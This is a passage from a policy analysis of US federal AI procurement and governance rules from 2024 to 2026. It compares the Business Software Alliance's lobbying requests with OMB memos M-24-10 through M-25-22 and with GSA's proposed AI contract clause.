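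BSA objected to the requirements in New York City's existing law on hiring software that employers commission an independent third-party audit for bias and publish the results, including the rates at which the tool selected people from different groups. BSA feared that the audits would expose confidential information and that low published rates might discourage people from applying. OMB's approach was closer to BSA's preferences. An agency's own staff could do the independent evaluation if they had not been directly involved in developing the system, and OMB did not require agencies to publish selection rates.

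If the vendor declined to hand over its training data, the agency could proceed with an adequate description of the data. If the vendor also refused to provide a description, the agency could not complete the assessment, and from 1 December 2024 it could not use the tool without an extension or a waiver. The memo set no penalty for the vendor. If the agency had already bought the tool, the contract would determine whether it still had to pay.

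To get an extension, the agency would have had to justify it in detail, explain how it was limiting the risks in the meantime, and provide a plan for complying. A waiver would have been harder to defend, because the Chief AI Officer would have had to find that obtaining the data description increased risk overall or unacceptably impeded critical operations. A vendor's wish for secrecy would rarely meet either test, especially if staff could go back to reading the applications themselves.

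The agency would have had the most leverage before signing a contract. M-24-10 exempted trials run only to decide whether to buy a tool, so the agency could have tried several and rejected any whose vendor would not describe its data. EPIC proposed going further by requiring vendors to disclose a system's capabilities, data requirements, intended uses and limitations when they bid. That would have helped with new purchases, but an agency already dependent on one company's software would still have had to negotiate with that company.

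## What BSA asked for next, and what replaced the memo

On 29 March 2024, a day after issuing M-24-10, OMB published a request for information, *Responsible Procurement of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024). BSA replied on 25 April with its *Comments on OMB RFI on Responsible Procurement of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), but its announcement of the comments listed no recommendations. A letter that BSA sent in March 2025 gives a much fuller idea of what it wanted. Much of that letter is about the procurement rules OMB had written by then.

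### The 2024 procurement memo

In *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), known as M-24-18, OMB told agencies how to write M-24-10's safeguards into contracts. OMB dated the memo 24 September, and the White House released it on 3 October. Agencies had until 1 December to amend existing contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. For most other AI contracts, the rules applied only to solicitations issued from late March 2025.

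For AI in the two risk categories, agencies had to consider asking vendors for eight kinds of information. These included the system's performance for particular demographic groups, the source and selection of its training data, any overlap between training and test data, and its known limitations. If an agency needed any of this to comply with M-24-10, it had to put the request in the solicitation or the contract. OMB also suggested requesting training logs complete enough to reproduce the training, which a vendor could regard as revealing how it built the system. But OMB told agencies to consider whether a vendor was a developer or a deployer, the distinction BSA had promoted since 2023.

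OMB wanted contracts to require vendors to report serious AI incidents within 72 hours or in "a timely manner", depending on severity. Each agency would define a serious incident for itself, so a vendor with 20 agency customers could face 20 definitions.

Generative AI bought for general use across an agency had its own rules. Vendors would have to mark realistic synthetic images, audio and video as AI-generated. They would also have to document how they trained the system and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. OMB encouraged agencies to ask for tests in nine areas, including information about chemical and nuclear weapons and copyright violations.

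### BSA's letter to Russell Vought

President Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American AI leadership on 23 January 2025 and directed OMB to revise both memos. BSA, now calling itself the Business Software Alliance, wrote to the new OMB director, Russell Vought, on 12 March. BSA asked him to streamline how the government buys and uses AI but also argued for "robust governance measures", according to Weber's *BSA Outlines Proposals for OMB on Federal AI Placement* (2025).

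BSA's summary, *Letter to Office of Management and Budget on Revisions to OMB Memos* (2025), lists five recommendations on M-24-10 and eight on M-24-18. OMB replaced both memos on 3 April. The last column compares BSA's recommendations with the new memos.

| BSA's request | What it would change in practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **M-24-10** | | |
| Keep removing barriers to AI adoption | Agencies would have better infrastructure, more usable data and trained staff | Met |
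| Base risk management on one consensus- and risk-based framework | A vendor could organize its evidence the same way for every agency | Not met |
| Confine the safeguards to high-risk uses | Fewer products would need them | Met |
| Streamline impact assessments | Agencies would do less paperwork before using a system | Partly met |
| Harmonize vendor paperwork and let agencies use AI that others have approved | A vendor would not have to start again with each customer | Partly met: shared templates and reuse of assessments, but no duty to accept another agency's approval |
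| **M-24-18** | | |
| Prioritize commercial AI products | Agencies would look for existing products before commissioning their own | Not met: the stated preference is for American products |
| Make FedRAMP more efficient | Cloud products would reach agencies sooner | Not met: neither memo mentions FedRAMP |
| Ensure regulatory consistency | Vendors would face fewer conflicting rules | Partly met: the memos work together, but agencies still write their own policies |
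| End disclosure of sensitive proprietary information | Vendors could keep training methods and similar details to themselves | Partly met |
| Narrow and harmonize incident reporting, with more time to report | Vendors would report fewer events, later and on common terms | Largely met, by deletion |
| Use open technical standards to show where AI content came from | People could check content from different vendors in the same way | Not met |
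| Clarify the testing of generative AI and make its safeguards more effective | Vendors would know which risks to test for | Partly met: OMB removed the requirements without clarifying them |
| Make obligations feasible | Vendors could fix a problem before an agency stopped using their product, and release updates without first meeting a performance standard | Not met |

Vought's staff had only 22 days between the letter and the new memos, and had probably drafted much of the text already. BSA may therefore have had little influence on the changes it welcomed.

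### One category for high-impact AI

The replacement for M-24-10 is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). OMB merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single category, "high-impact AI". It kept the "principal basis" wording of 2024. AI now belongs in the category if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights, access to services, health and safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. (In the procurement memo issued the same day, OMB misquoted its own definition as "the primary basis", which sounds like a higher bar.)

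A list of 15 purposes replaced the two lists of 14. The new list omits child custody, monitoring public-housing tenants and copying a person's voice, although the general definition could still cover them.

The change to the presumption probably matters more to vendors. M-24-10 required agencies to presume that AI was high risk if it would "significantly influence" a listed activity. Under M-25-21, the presumption applies only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. For example, software might summarize a veteran's disability file for an examiner who also reads the whole file. M-24-10 would probably have presumed that software to be rights-impacting, but M-25-21 probably would not treat it as high-impact.

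This removes the difference between the two thresholds and meets BSA's request to confine the safeguards to high-risk uses. But it makes the list less useful to an unsure official. She can see from the list that disability claims are important, but she already knew that, and she still has to work out how heavily the examiner relies on the software.

The presumption also became easier to rebut. An official below the Chief AI Officer can now decide that a listed use is not high-impact and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. Agencies must still publish a summary of each decision, as far as law and policy allow. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply the practices where they can.

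### A longer impact assessment and no NIST framework

OMB kept the AI impact assessment, and the new version is not obviously simpler. It has seven parts:

1. the AI's purpose and expected benefit;
2. the quality of the data and the capability of the model;
3. possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties;
4. a schedule for reassessment;
5. costs and savings;
6. the comments of an independent reviewer within the agency;
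7. the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

Some of this is not new, since M-24-10 already required an independent evaluation and regular reviews. The data requirements are easier for vendors because they drop M-24-10's questions about representativeness and gaps. Agencies need "a summary of the data used" to build, test and run the AI, with a description of how it was collected and prepared.

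Unlike the 2023 draft, M-25-21 has no test of whether the AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The signature shows who is responsible for accepting a risk, but OMB set no standard for when that person should refuse.

OMB did not adopt the single framework BSA requested, and instead encouraged agencies to continue developing "agency-specific practices". BSA's summary of the letter does not name the framework it wanted, but Goodloe had asked for NIST's in 2023. OMB had recommended the NIST AI RMF in M-24-10 and M-24-18, but neither M-25-21 nor M-25-22, the new procurement memo, mentions NIST.

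The framework's future then became less certain. The Trump administration's AI action plan calls for removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026) reports that an industry letter in February 2026 urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to keep the framework, calling it "the ideal vehicle" for the administration's priorities. Lobbyists expected a revised version soon.

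### Buying AI under M-25-22

OMB replaced M-24-18 with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). For ordinary AI contracts, the old rules had applied to new solicitations for less than two weeks. The new rules applied to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025.

Vendors gained most on disclosure. OMB dropped the list of eight kinds of information and the suggestion about training logs. For high-impact uses, agencies should now require "sufficient descriptive information" to complete the impact assessment, a phrase from OMB's 2023 draft. Contracts must also describe how the vendor tests its product. M-25-22 has no exemption for trade secrets, so an agency can still ask for sensitive details it believes it needs for its assessment. The vendor can decline, but it would lose the sale.

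BSA had asked for narrower incident reporting, and OMB removed the AI-specific clause. Rules on cybersecurity incidents and privacy breaches still apply. But suppose a vendor discovers that a faulty update has caused its benefits software to reject valid claims. No breach has occurred, so the agency may have to find the error through its own monitoring unless it negotiated its own reporting term. BSA also wanted agencies to use the same approach, and leaving reporting to each contract does not achieve that.

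OMB also deleted the rules specific to generative AI and promised "playbooks" on the subject instead. The deletion spared vendors the open-ended testing that BSA had complained about. It also removed the requirement to mark synthetic content, which BSA had wanted OMB to improve.

BSA arguably ended up worse off on new versions of a product. It had asked OMB to eliminate "the requirement" that vendors meet performance standards before releasing an update, because this could delay improvements. The complaint is reasonable for cloud software, where a vendor normally runs the same version for all its customers. But in M-24-18, OMB had only told agencies to consider such a requirement. Its recommendation in M-25-22 was, if anything, stronger: agencies "are encouraged to require" these standards, or a return to the previous version if a new one fails them.

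### Safeguards that disappeared

Before the new memos came out, a coalition led by the ACLU (2025) urged the administration to keep M-24-10's minimum practices. It argued that federal law required parts of the memo, including the inventories of AI uses and guidance on reducing discriminatory bias. The White House (2025) presented the revision as a way to fix slow adoption, which Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

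Much of the structure the coalition had defended remains. Agencies must still test high-impact AI before use, assess it, monitor it, train its operators, keep humans responsible for it and stop using it if it does not comply. They must also publish their inventories.

Most of the cuts were to protections for individuals. M-25-21 gives people a chance to appeal an AI-enabled decision "when appropriate", but it doesn't require agencies to tell them that AI was involved. Only people in pilot programs can still opt out of AI, and only "when possible". OMB also dropped the separate duty to check for uneven performance across demographic groups. Agencies must still watch for violations of civil rights law, but software can work badly for one group without clearly breaking the law.

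M-25-21 also gave agencies another 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the minimum practices in place. M-24-10's deadline had passed in December 2024, four months before OMB rescinded that memo. OMB can ask for the documentation at any time, but agencies do not have to publish it, so outsiders can judge compliance mainly from the inventories and the summaries of waivers and rebutted presumptions.

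### GSA's contract clause

A month before that deadline, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed to put AI rules into the contracts it manages for agencies across the government. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), took the definition of "American AI Systems" from M-25-22. The clause would override any other contract terms on AI, including a vendor's commercial license, according to Crowell's *AI for Government* (2026). GSA gave companies about two weeks to comment, then delayed the clause and moved the comment deadline to 3 April, as the law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

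On 1 April, BSA (2026) asked for significant changes, including a broader exception for commercial products and stronger intellectual property rights for contractors. Four civil-society groups, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy and EPIC, commented two days later in *Request for Comment* (2026). GSA then produced a second draft, limited to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. That draft was still a proposal on 3 August, the date of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

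In its response to the second draft, *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), BSA mainly objected that many of the companies covered could not comply. GSA would make the contractor pass the clause on to whoever developed, operated, integrated or provided the model. A software company that builds its product on someone else's model usually cannot impose government terms on the developer, and the publisher of a free model may not answer the company's emails. BSA also quoted three senators who had objected that contractors would be liable for AI suppliers with no direct relationship to the government.

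BSA wanted GSA to limit the clause to developers of language models. This extends its old argument about developers and deployers, and would put the burden on a few members, such as OpenAI and Cohere, while sparing many others. But when an agency buys a model inside another company's software, GSA may have no contract with the developer, so a clause limited to developers might bind nobody in that sale. BSA's answer was to have the contractor disclose which models it uses and let the agency decide whether to accept them.

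Several requirements that BSA had opposed in OMB's memos returned in stricter form in GSA's proposed clause. M-24-18 had set a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious AI incidents. GSA would apply a 72-hour deadline to any known failure to follow the clause, and would require daily updates after a security incident until the contractor resolved it. BSA asked for periodic updates instead, and for the 72 hours to start only once a company had confirmed a reportable incident. GSA would also require 30 days' notice of material changes to a service. BSA pointed out that this could delay urgent security patches, which GSA could prevent with a simple exception.

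The draft would also give the government ownership of "custom developments". BSA feared that a company that improved its fraud-detection product partly for an agency could lose the right to sell the improvement to anyone else. BSA proposed limiting government ownership to work that an agency had specifically paid for.

Other parts of the clause have no precedent in the 2024 memos. GSA wants to carry out M-26-04, a later OMB memo that requires contracts to address two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The government could test a product against its own benchmarks without revealing its data or methods, unless it took action against the vendor. It could also charge the vendor for the cost of removing a product that failed. BSA asked the government to publish its benchmarks and to require only "commercially reasonable efforts" from vendors.

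Keeping test questions secret is reasonable because a vendor could otherwise tune its product to them, and OMB had told agencies in M-25-22 to keep their test data from vendors. Charging a company for failing a neutrality standard it could not read in advance is much harder to justify.
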